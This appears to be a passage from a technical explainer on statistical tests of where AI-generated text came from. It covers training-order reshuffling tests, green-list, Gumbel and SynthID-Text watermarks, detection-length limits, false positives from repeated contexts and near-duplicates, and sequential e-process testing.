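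### Results on small models, and after fine-tuning

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Kuditipudi and colleagues did most of their experiments on models with about three million parameters. They trained each one on 500,000 short children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. The suspect texts were continuations of up to 32 tokens, pooled into larger collections.

When the copies repeated only the last 2% of training, 320 tokens (ten continuations) were enough for p-values below 0.001. The test worked across a range of temperatures. It was more effective on a 24-million-parameter version of the model, which suggests it may also work on larger ones.

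Fine-tuning reduces the test's power. If the suspect trains A on more stories, the resulting model is less like A, so A loses its advantage over the copies. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to offset this by briefly training A and every copy on the suspect text before scoring it. This made the test substantially more robust, but only with much more text. Even with 32,000 tokens, the test lost power with or without this step once the suspect had fine-tuned on 5,000 stories, 1% of the number in the original training run. Repeating a larger share of A's training gave better protection but took more compute.

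It isn't clear how this result carries over to full-sized models. For a model trained on four trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Most derivatives of large models would remain detectable if detection depends on the amount of further training as a fraction of the original, but they might not if it depends on how far the weights move.

Banaei and colleagues offer some reason for optimism. They put their model through the full official post-training for OLMo 2 1B, which included instruction examples, preference data and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect of having read a document survived. The effect also became less consistent between documents, and 77% of it survived when measured against that variation. But they applied identical post-training to the comparison model, which a tester can't do without knowing the suspect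 model's recipe. They also measured probabilities for training documents, whereas the reshuffling test uses text the model writes.

### Two retrained copies are too few

To try the test at a realistic scale without the expense of retraining, Kuditipudi and colleagues used existing OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how OLMo 2's developers ran the last stage of the 7B model's training three times on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. The 1B model also has three such runs. The researchers treated one of the three models as A, generated text with it, and used the other two as the retrained copies.

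With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.0014 for the 7B model. The middle half of the 1B results ran from 0.00006 to 0.14, and the 7B results were similarly scattered. For shorter texts, the 1B median did not fall steadily as length increased. It was 0.17 at 32 tokens, 0.10 at 96, 0.11 at 160 and 0.13 at 320.

These p-values are much weaker evidence than they look. They come from treating the statistic as a z-score, which assumes that s is the true standard deviation, but with two copies s is estimated from only two numbers. If both copies give the text nearly the same score, s is close to zero and z can be enormous, even for a text unrelated to A.

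An exact p-value would use only the ranks of the scores. With two copies, A would get the highest score by chance one time in three, so the p-value can't go below 1/3 however long the text is. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 copies. Training each one on 50 billion tokens would take about 50 trillion tokens in total, about twelve times as many as the whole original run.

A tester who assumes that the scores follow a bell curve can do better than ranks. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare one unusual patient with a handful of controls. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person with synesthesia, explains that z-scores exaggerate how abnormal the patient is when the control group is small, and uses a modified t-test instead. Here, that test divides z by √(1 + 1/k) to allow for error in the copies' mean, then compares the result with a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees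 of freedom.

For the 7B model, the reported p-value of 0.0014 corresponds to a z-score of 2.98. Dividing by √1.5 gives 2.43, and a t-distribution with one degree of freedom exceeds that value with probability 0.12. The same calculation raises the 1B median from 0.006 to 0.15. The paper doesn't report these corrected figures, and they depend on the bell-curve assumption, but they show how much of the apparent significance came from treating s as exact. If the bell-curve assumption holds, 12% of unrelated texts would get a reported p-value below 0.001 in this set-up.

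The effect is most obvious for very short texts. With a single 32-token continuation, a quarter of the 7B trials had a reported p-value of 0.000027 or lower. About 9% of unrelated texts would get a p-value that low by chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues checked their approximation by training an independent copy of a TinyStories model from scratch with a different random seed. They used it to write texts for which the null hypothesis was true. The resulting p-values were conservative, meaning that a p-value below any given level occurred no more often than it should. This is good evidence for the TinyStories results, but it doesn't extend to the OLMo 2 results, because the problem there is having only two copies.

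In the OLMo 2 experiment, three quarters of the 7B trials still had scores that only about a fifth of unrelated texts would reach, so the text probably did carry evidence of the training order. But the experiment can't establish a false-positive rate close to 0.001.

The first few additional copies would help the most. The last column below gives the z-score that A needs for a p-value of 0.001 under the corrected calculation. If the standard deviation were known exactly, A would need 3.09.

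| Retrained copies | Lowest possible rank p-value | Z-score needed for p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 390 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3.7 |

Ten copies seem a reasonable compromise. For OLMo 2 7B, they would require 500 billion tokens of training, an eighth of what the original run used. A large developer could afford that for an important dispute and could reuse the copies in every later case about the same model. The p-value would depend on the bell-curve assumption, which the developer could check by scoring many texts known to be unrelated.

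According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the released OLMo 2 7B averages the weights of all three runs, whereas the experiment tested a model from one run before averaging. Text from the released model may not favor any one of the three training orders. To test that model, the developer would have to retrain and average several sets of three runs. The released 1B model doesn't have this problem because it comes from a single run.

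### Text with one probability per token

A tester who can't choose the prompts but can see the log-probability of each token in the replies is between the text-only and query settings. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, studied this case with a statistic based on the gap in sequence likelihood, which requires neither retraining nor a training transcript. Across 182 model variants in six families, the statistic separated descendants of a known model from closely related non-descendants with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00.

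That means it takes much less computation than reshuffling, but a developer can't use the statistic to identify which derivative a service is running. Kim and Lee conclude that such evidence is good enough for screening but not for definitive attribution. A developer could use it to choose which suspects are worth testing with retrained copies.

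## Tests for a watermark planted during generation

A watermark is a difference that the provider plants on purpose, whereas the tests described so far rely on unintended differences. The software that chooses each token needs random numbers, which the provider can compute from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the tokens of a text fit them.

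*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) frames the null hypothesis as the text being independent of the key. As in the order tests, the provider supplies the randomness, so the tester knows the null distribution in advance. The test needs neither a training transcript nor the prompt, so it works in the text-only setting.

Short texts can be enough to detect a watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 36 tokens have a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The partition test, which also uses only text, needs millions of tokens.

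### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme repeats the same steps for every token:

1. Use the previous token to seed a random number generator.
2. Split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
3. Multiply the probability of every green token by e^δ, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Sample the next token as usual.

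With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model writes the green one 88% of the time. If the red word starts with a 99% probability and the green one with 1%, the green one rises only to 7%. The watermark therefore has little effect where the next word is nearly certain. A stricter version bans red words altogether, so a model that has written "Barack" can't continue with "Obama" if "Obama" is red.

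To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the z-score is

z = (G − γT) / √( T γ(1 − γ) )

Kirchenbauer and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when z is above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. When half the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens has a green share g, the formula becomes z = 2(g − ½)√T. Reaching z = 4 takes about 180 tokens at a green share of 0.65 and about 4,400 at 0.53.

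At those lengths the test has only about 50% power. The table adds the lengths needed to catch nine in ten, assuming independent tokens:

| Green share | Typical z-score reaches 4 | 90% power at z = 4 | 90% power at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 44 tokens | 70 | 47 |
| 0.65 | 180 | 300 | 210 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 690 | 470 |
| 0.53 | 4,400 | 7,700 | 5,300 |

The third row matches the earlier two-word example, except that the tester no longer needs to know source B's habits, because the key guarantees the 50% baseline.

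In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment, OPT-1.3B, an open model, generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On average, 159.5 tokens per passage were green, for a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% of the passages scored above the threshold of 4. All the misses came from the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, typically when the model was reproducing text it had memorized.

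The z-score relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor for short texts. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with the exact binomial probability of getting at least G green tokens. The 36-token example had 28 green tokens where chance would give 9. Its exact p-value is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, hundreds of times larger than the published figure, though still tiny.

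A green list also changes how the model writes. If a word has a probability of 1% and its only rival has 99%, then with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the rare word appears about 2.3% of the time, averaged over all possible lists. The bias therefore doesn't average out over keys, although Fernandez and colleagues state that it does. Their benchmarks are consistent with a small loss of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 20.5% across six tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge without a watermark and 19.1% with green lists.

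### Aaronson's scheme

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that doesn't change the model's probabilities. It is often called the Gumbel watermark, after a probability distribution in an equivalent formula. OpenAI has implemented it internally, according to *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026).

The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number U(w) between 0 and 1 for every token w in the vocabulary. If p(w) is the model's probability for w, the software writes the token with the largest value of

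U(w)^(1/p(w))

In the earlier example, the model has written "The sun" and gives "is" a probability of 0.40, "was" 0.25, "also" 0.20 and "shines" 0.10. Suppose the key gives these words the numbers 0.50, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.60. The values are about 0.18, 0.008, 0.59 and 0.006, so the software writes "also", provided no other word scores higher. The less likely a word is, the closer its number must be to 1 for the software to choose it.

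The scheme preserves the model's distribution because the key's numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes −log U(w) behave like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, once per minute on average. Dividing it by p(w) gives the waiting time for an alarm that rings at a rate of p(w) per minute. The word with the largest U(w)^(1/p(w)) is the one whose alarm rings first. Since the rates add up to 1, each word w is chosen with probability exactly p(w).

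This holds on average over keys. For one fixed key, the choice is deterministic, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same reply unless the provider adds another source of variation.

The detector needs only the number V belonging to each word that appears in the text. Aaronson's test adds up the scores

−log(1 − V)

In the example, "also" has V = 0.90 and scores 2.3. If the text has nothing to do with the key, V is uniform and the average score is 1. The total over T tokens then follows a gamma distribution with mean T and variance T, as Fernandez and colleagues show, and the p-value for a total of s is

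Γ(T, s) / Γ(T)

where Γ(T, s) is the upper incomplete gamma function. With 100 tokens, a p-value of 0.001 takes a total of about 134.

Watermarking raises the average score per token by at least 0.645 (π²/6 − 1) times the entropy. One hundred tokens with an average entropy of 1 nat would have an average total score of at least 164, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With an average entropy of 0.5 nats, this minimum falls to 132, just short of the threshold.

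Fernandez and colleagues compared Aaronson's scheme with green lists on replies from a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, scoring about 150 tokens per reply. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, Aaronson's scheme detected 71% of replies at a temperature of 1. Green lists detected 44% with δ = 2 and 88% with δ = 4. Green lists can therefore be easier to detect, but only if the provider accepts larger changes to the text. Aaronson's scheme left the average benchmark score almost unchanged.

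### The entropy limit

Su and colleagues prove that all watermarks that preserve the model's distribution face the same limit. The KL divergence available per token between watermarked text and ordinary text from the same model equals the entropy of the next-token distribution.

To prove this, suppose the tester knows both the key and the model's probabilities. If the watermark is present, the key determines the token w, so w had probability 1. If it is absent, w had its usual probability p(w). The log-likelihood ratio is therefore log(1/p(w)), and its average over the model's choices is the entropy.

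In the earlier example, the position after "The sun" can supply at most 1.4 nats of evidence on average, and the position after "The sun also" at most 0.5. A position with only one possible continuation supplies none. This exact limit doesn't apply to green lists because they change the probabilities, but they also provide little evidence when one word is nearly certain.

Most detectors get much less than the limit because they don't use the model's probabilities. When two words are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but the number V provides only 0.19 by Su and colleagues' formula. Fernandez and colleagues tried a score that does use these probabilities, and it gave far lower p-values on unedited text but lost its advantage after any edit.

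*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains the limit without KL divergence. Its false-positive guarantee covers every outside writer, including one who always writes the same text x. The key can therefore mark x as suspicious with probability at most α, the false-positive rate. If the model writes x half the time and α is 0.001, the test can catch the model at most 0.2% of the times it writes x. An ideal watermark can reliably catch only texts that the model writes with probability α or less.

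### How detection time depends on entropy

If a watermark can supply H nats per token, the required length should grow roughly as 1/H. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proves that any distribution-preserving scheme that uses fresh randomness for each token needs at least

log( 1/(4α) ) / H

tokens to keep both error rates at or below α. For α = 0.001 and H = 0.1 nats, that is about 55 tokens.

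The guarantee for Aaronson's test is much weaker, requiring text of length proportional to log(1/α)/H². Each token raises the expected total by an amount proportional to the entropy H, so halving H quadruples the length needed.

Huang and colleagues show that about log(1/H)/H tokens are enough to detect a watermark when every token is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that no watermark can do much better. But their optimal watermark depends on the model's distribution, and Lattimore notes that it isn't a simple practical procedure. Lattimore instead keeps Aaronson's way of generating text and changes only the score.

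The problem shows up in a language with two words, where the model writes a rare word with probability β and a common word otherwise. The common word's values of V are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as in unmarked text, so they provide little evidence. The model chooses the rare word only when that word's V is very close to 1, typically within about β. Nearly all the useful evidence therefore comes from a few extreme values.

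Aaronson's score gives a rare word roughly log(1/β) points, or about 4.6 when β is 0.01. That is too little to stand out from the random variation of the hundred or so tokens around it. Lattimore's score is

min( 1/√ε, 1/√(1 − V) ) − (2 − √ε), with ε = log(1/α)/n

where n is the number of tokens. The subtracted constant makes the average zero under the null. Before this subtraction, a value of V = 0.99 scores 10 and V = 0.5 scores 1.4, so extreme values count for much more.

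The cap of 1/√ε keeps a single extreme value from determining the result. With 1,000 tokens and α = 0.001, the cap is about 12. In the two-word language, the test needs text of length proportional to log(n) · log(1/α) / (β(1 − β)), which is close to 1/H apart from logarithmic factors.

A simpler test makes the gain easier to calculate. If the tester knew β, they could count how often V exceeds 1 − β. This happens at a rate of β in unmarked text and about 1.63β in marked text. The next table compares this count with Aaronson's test and Huang and colleagues' optimum, at 90% power and a false-positive rate of 0.001. The figures come from the formulas in these papers, with a bell-curve approximation for the last two columns.

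| Frequency of the rare word | Entropy per token | Best possible watermark | Counting extreme values | Aaronson's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 nats | 34 tokens | 470 | 330 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 | 230 | 5,500 | 8,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0079 | 2,300 | 56,000 | 380,000 |

When the rare word becomes ten times rarer, the best possible watermark and the counting test eventually need ten times as much text. Aaronson's test needs more than 40 times as much between the last two rows. Lattimore's score scales similarly to the counting test but doesn't require β. It gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, from 0.75 to 0.875 and so on, so it can detect a rare word of any frequency, but covering every range adds the extra logarithmic factor.

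The better rate may not help with ordinary prose. In the first row, where the rare word appears one time in ten, Aaronson's test needs less text than the count. Lattimore found that the new score beat Aaronson's on artificial examples but did slightly worse on real language, probably because of the logarithmic and constant factors.

The improvement also depends on how the entropy is distributed. Suppose most positions allow only one word, and a small share β allow two equally likely words. The average entropy is proportional to β, but Lattimore's test still needs about 1/β² tokens, because the one-word positions add noise but no evidence. Code and factual answers may resemble this case more than the two-word language.

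If a substitute model that takes little compute could identify the forced positions, the tester could ignore them and would need much less text. When one position in 20 offers a free choice between two words, Aaronson's test needs about 31,000 tokens for 90% power at the 0.001 level. Scoring only the free positions would reduce this to below 2,000.

Lattimore's proof that the test is nearly optimal assumes that the next-token distributions are independent draws from a single source, and that this source treats all tokens alike. In real text, a predictable quotation may follow a passage where many words were plausible, and some words are always more common than others. The proof doesn't rule out a much better detector that uses such patterns. The false-positive guarantee also doesn't cover every text, because it assumes that the key's numbers are independent, which fails when the same context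 occurs twice.

### Choosing the score

Li and colleagues took a different approach in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025. They assumed that no word ever has a probability above 1 − Δ and looked for the score with the best guaranteed performance over all such distributions. For Aaronson's scheme with Δ of at most ½, the hardest case is a language with just two words, of probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ. The optimal score is the log-likelihood ratio for that case:

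log( V^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + V^(1/Δ − 1) )

The score can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however close V is to 1, whereas Aaronson's score has no upper limit. The tester has to choose Δ, and Su and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.01. The guarantee applies to the worst case in very long texts, and Lattimore considers it unclear whether the score also adapts well to easier cases. Real models often give a single word a probability of almost 1, which violates the assumption for any useful Δ.

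A tester can also compare the whole distribution of the V values with the expected one instead of adding up scores. Statisticians call this a goodness-of-fit test. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, tried eight such tests on text from three open models. They compared them with the best of the existing scores, including Li and colleagues' rule. These are the shares of watermarked texts missed at a 1% false-positive rate:

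| Watermark | Temperature | Tokens | Best existing score | Anderson–Darling test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | 0.7 | 200 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aaronson's | 0.3 | 200 | 18.5% | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Aaronson's | 0.3 | 400 | 15.1% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.7 | 200 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.3 | 200 | 58.8% | 53.5% | 36.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.3 | 400 | 44.4% | 24.5% | 10.4% |

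At a temperature of 0.7, 200 tokens are enough for almost any of these tests, so the choice of score matters little. At 0.3, the models' output is more predictable, and the goodness-of-fit tests have a large advantage at 400 tokens. He and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to repetition, which is common in low-temperature text and produces repeated values of V. When they removed the repeats, the goodness-of-fit tests performed about as well as the existing scores. Repetition also affects false positives, so this part of the advantage should be interpreted cautiously. The choice of test doesn't matter for green lists, because each token is either green or red and every test reduces to counting.

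### SynthID-Text in use

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes how it works. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses a different key and the preceding tokens to assign every candidate a 0 or a 1. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner becomes the next token in the text. With three keys, the tournament has three rounds and starts with eight candidates.

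The detector recomputes the zeros and ones for each token in the text and averages them. The expected average is ½ without the watermark and higher with it. For a single round, the expected value is

½ + ¼ × (probability that two random draws from the model differ)

Two equally likely words therefore give 0.625, while a 99-to-1 choice gives 0.505. The tournament preserves the model's distribution on average over keys, so it has the same entropy limit as Aaronson's scheme.

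Google DeepMind tested the watermark on some of its Gemini chatbot's live traffic. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), user ratings showed no statistically significant difference between responses with and without the watermark. Anthropic uses a version of the method in its Claude models to comply with European Union rules that took effect on August 2, 2026.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar sampling settings. Detection is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and educational organizations can apply for access, as can some companies that have to check their own Claude output. A university could therefore use it to investigate an essay,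 but the student could not easily check the result.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the number of keys or the length of the context, so outsiders can't calculate how much text the detector needs. Anthropic says only that detection works poorly on small samples and that code and factual passages carry less of the signal. Results from He et al. suggest that a few hundred tokens of prose with fairly free word choice would be enough at the 1% significance level, if Anthropic's version is about as strong as the one they tested. An accusation would require a stricter level and therefore more text.

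### What a positive result identifies

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the text depends on the key, but not which model's weights produced the probabilities. Huang and colleagues make this point about every scheme whose detector works without the model. If a provider can use one detector for all models, the result can't show which of them generated the text.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic uses the same keys for several models. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to write a 40-digit number after a short phrase and then to choose one of four fruits. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should make the preferred fruit depend on the final digits. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear dependence in September 2026, before Anthropic listed it as watermarked, but showed a clear one in November, after the listing. Its pattern of preferences then had a correlation of 0.86 with that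 of Claude Fable 5.1, and two newer models showed similar patterns.

Shared keys would explain this, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as watermarked, showed no such pattern, and an open model without a watermark produced an effect as large as Fable's. Desyatirikov concludes that only the provider's detector can establish whether a given reply is watermarked. If the keys are shared, that detector can't distinguish Fable's text from Sonnet's.

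A provider that wants to identify a particular model can give each one its own key. The detector then tries all the keys and corrects the smallest p-value for the number of attempts. With M independent keys and a smallest p-value of p, the corrected value is

1 − (1 − p)^M

or roughly M times p when p is very small. Fernandez and colleagues simulated this with keys for individual users. With 1,000 keys and texts averaging 149 tokens, they named the right user 51% of the time with Aaronson's scheme and 59% with green lists, at an overall false-positive rate of one in a million. With ten keys, the figures were 61% and 69%. Separate keys for a few model versions would therefore cost little power.

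Even then, the watermark can't replace the audits that customers use to check whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model. The provider holds the keys and can apply the advertised model's key to any other model, so text could get a perfect watermark score even if a different model wrote all of it.

A positive result also doesn't establish who wrote a text in the ordinary sense. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with marked documents. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for a strong signal, but it confirms that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. It also says the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Either use might break the rules at a university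 that bans Claude, but a student accused of having Claude write an essay could reasonably say that Claude only translated the student's own work.

The most serious limitation is that whoever generates the text has to apply the watermark. In these schemes, the sampling software adds the signal, which is not stored in the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open model, or steals a closed one, can run it with ordinary random numbers. The text will then be independent of the key, so the detector should not reject the null hypothesis. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence about whether an untrusted party is using the model.

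When a developer suspects that another company's chat service is using its model, the usefulness of a watermark depends on how the company accesses the model. If the service secretly forwards customers' prompts to the developer's servers, the replies carry the watermark, and the developer can collect as many as the test needs. If the company runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, it can switch off the watermark, so the developer needs evidence that the company can't simply remove, such as the model's probabilities or the order of its training data.

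## When a reported p-value can be trusted

A test with a stated false-positive rate of 0.001 should wrongly reject about one in a thousand true null hypotheses. The actual rate depends on how the tester worked out the statistic's distribution when the null is true. A mistake in that distribution affects every p-value the test produces, and readers can't detect it from the p-values alone.

### What each null takes for granted

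Watermark tests get their null distribution from a random key, and order tests get theirs from a random shuffle, so their p-values are valid for text on any subject by any unrelated human or model. The developer chose the key or did the shuffle, and can document how.

A null hypothesis based on a minimum distance relies on the empirical assumption that every other source differs from model A by at least a chosen amount. In the earlier two-word example, A writes the first word with probability 0.6, and the tester assumed that the alternative writes it with probability 0.5. If the text actually came from an unrelated model that writes it with probability 0.55, a test designed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 wrongly attributes the text to A about 6% of the time at 240 tokens. Because the assumed distance is too large, this error becomes more likely with more text, reaching 50% at 960 tokens.

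Comparisons with reference models have the same problem, as seen with the separately trained Pythia models. Using only a few reference models also gives a poor estimate of the spread.

The last option is to calibrate the threshold on a sample of human texts so that the test flags only a chosen share of them. The resulting false positive rate applies to new texts that resemble the sample.

| Source of the null | Assumption | False-positive rate | What can break it |
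|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key | The text is independent of the key, and every token gets fresh numbers | Guaranteed | Repeated contexts |
| Shuffled training order | The developer shuffled at random and disclosed the real order | Guaranteed | Training in phases, a forged transcript |
| Minimum distance | Every other source is far enough from A | Guaranteed only if the distance is right | A close relative of A |
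| Sample of human text | New texts come from the same population as the sample | Calibrated | A new genre, period or group of writers |

### Repeated contexts

The guarantee for watermarks can fail in ordinary prose because phrases repeat. The random numbers depend on the preceding few tokens, so when those tokens occur again, the detector uses the same numbers again. If the next token is also the same, it counts the same evidence twice.

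Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token human text contains the same combination of context and token 20 times. The key gives all 20 occurrences the same colour. Half the time that colour is green, and they add 20 green tokens instead of the ten expected by chance. This raises the false-positive rate from a nominal 0.001 to about 0.02, even though only a tenth of the text is repetitive.

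Earlier researchers had checked false-positive rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts, far too few to verify a rate of one in 100,000. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and tested each with ten keys, giving a million tests in which the null hypothesis was true. Z-tests produced far too many false positives. Replacing the normal approximation with exact formulas reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it, because those formulas are exact only when tokens are independent.

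In one example, the green-list test gave a p-value of 10⁻²¹ to an article about a genus of thrips (a small insect) that contains a long run of line breaks. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, a p-value that low requires about 135 green tokens where chance would give 64. If most of those green tokens came from one repeated combination, roughly one key in four would make that combination green and produce a similar result.

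Fernandez and colleagues correct for repetition by scoring each combination of context and token only the first time it occurs. The observed false positive rates then matched the theoretical ones, except in a variant that uses a single green list for the whole text, where false positives remained slightly too common. Lengthening the context also reduces repetition, but they estimate that reliable p-values would require a context much longer than eight tokens. A longer context also makes the watermark easier to damage.

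Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, give this correction a theoretical basis. They show that repetition is normal in good writing, with examples such as Gatsby's repeated "Why of course you can!" They sort a text's scores into the smallest groups that are independent of one another, then look for the rule with the best guaranteed power. Such a rule exists for Aaronson's scheme, and it discards the repeats.

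The correction works for Aaronson's scheme because each word in the vocabulary has its own random number. If "the old" is followed by "man" in one place and "house" in another, the two scores are independent even though the context is the same. In the inverse-transform watermark, a single random number and a random ordering of the vocabulary determine the choice of word, so the scores for "man" and "house" are dependent. Cai and colleagues find that the best rule for this watermark must also account for the dependence within each group.

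Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, measured the effect across languages. Their watermark assigns its random scores to the bytes of the text instead of to tokens. They scored passages of up to 400 characters by human authors under five keys, once counting every occurrence and once counting each combination only once. The Chinese passages gave these false-positive rates:

| Threshold | Nominal rate | Counting every occurrence | Counting each combination once |
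|---|---|---|---|
| z above 2 | 2.28% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| z above 3 | 0.135% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| z above 4 | 0.003% | 0.48% | None in 7,500 tests |

The z-scores should have had a standard deviation of 1, but it was 1.33 when every occurrence counted and 0.98 after the correction. Repetition roughly doubles the false-positive rate at the lowest threshold and multiplies it by about 150 at the strictest. Accusing someone requires a strict threshold, so checking the false-positive rate only at the 5% level would miss most of the problem.

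German passages had a smaller excess, with a standard deviation of 1.14, and the standard deviation for English passages was close to 1. A likely reason for the difference is that the default context is eight bytes long. Chinese characters usually take three bytes each, so the context covers eight English letters but fewer than three Chinese characters, and the same context recurs more often in Chinese.

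### Near-duplicate texts

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. A standard deviation of 1.33 means the variance is 1.77 times what it should be, so those Chinese passages carried only as much information as 57% as many independent bytes would.

Whole texts can be redundant too. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 posts from an account that relies on 50 templates, with 20 versions of each. If the scores of posts from the same template have a correlation r, and those from different templates are independent, the effective sample size is

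1,000 / (1 + 19r)

A test that treats all 1,000 posts as independent then has the following real false-positive rate at a nominal 0.001, using a bell-curve approximation:

| Correlation between versions | Effective number of posts | Real false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 725 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 24% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which a tester could easily overlook, makes false positives 35 times as common. The tester can fix this by treating each template as one observation, either averaging the scores of its versions or keeping only one version.

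How much this matters depends on where the null distribution comes from. It fully affects tests that compare scores with a human sample, or a service's replies with a trusted copy's. For a watermark, only the combinations of context and token that the posts share are redundant, because new wording gets new pseudorandom numbers. The tester can remove this redundancy by discarding repeated combinations across the whole collection, not just within each post.

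In the order tests, duplicates can reduce power but don't affect the false-positive rate, because the real and shuffled orders all contain the same texts, duplicates included.

### Checking as the text arrives

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the length of the text was chosen in advance. A platform may instead want to retest an account's posts after each new one and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but this increases the false-positive rate. Testing at the 5% level both halfway through the text and at the end raises that rate to about 8%. If testing continues indefinitely, the z-score will eventually cross any fixed threshold even when the null hypothesis is true.

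Testing each post separately is no safer. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, consider a detector that accuses an account as soon as it flags any single text. If the detector is right about a share δ of human texts, the chance of a false accusation after T texts is

1 − δᵀ

With 99% accuracy on human texts, this comes to 63% after 100 posts.

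When Su and colleagues checked watermark tests that add up token scores, including Aaronson's, after every token, the false-positive rate quickly rose far above the nominal level. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (Luo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with two open models at the 5% level.

### E-processes

An e-process is a measure of evidence that a tester can check as often as desired. It works like the capital of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the null were true. Luo and colleagues give a simple version for Aaronson's watermark, in which each token has a score Z = −log(1 − V) that averages 1 in unmarked text:

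1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before looking at the next token's score, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1.
3. Look up the score Z and multiply the capital by (1 − λ)·e^(λZ).
4. Reject the null if the capital has reached 1/α. Otherwise, continue with the next token or stop.

When the text is independent of the key, the multiplier in the third step averages exactly 1 for any stake. In the earlier example, the word "also" scored 2.3, so with a stake of 0.4 it multiplies the capital by 1.51. If the next word has V = 0.5, its score is 0.69 and the multiplier is 0.79, so the capital falls to 1.19.

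For a false-positive rate α of 0.001, the tester rejects when the capital reaches 1,000. Fair bets can't raise the average capital above its starting value of 1. If the capital could reach 1,000 more than one time in a thousand, quitting at that moment would push the average above 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The tester can therefore stop at any time for any reason, or come back later with more text, and the false-positive rate will still be at most α.

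This freedom requires some extra text. With an entropy of 1 nat per token, the average score in watermarked text is at least 1.645. At that minimum, a stake of 0.4 raises the logarithm of the capital by about 0.147 per token, so the capital reaches 1,000 after about 47 tokens. Aaronson's ordinary test reaches a typical p-value of 0.001 at about 31 tokens, but only if the tester fixes the length beforehand. The ratio between the two lengths stays near 1.5 for weaker watermarks, provided the stake suits them.

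A badly chosen stake can prevent the test from ever detecting the watermark. If the average score is only 1.06, for example, a stake of 0.4 typically shrinks the capital by about 8% per token. If the average score μ is known, the best stake is 1 − 1/μ. Luo and colleagues estimate μ from the tokens read so far, or divide the starting capital among several stakes. Both methods keep the bets fair because the tester sets each stake before seeing the result.

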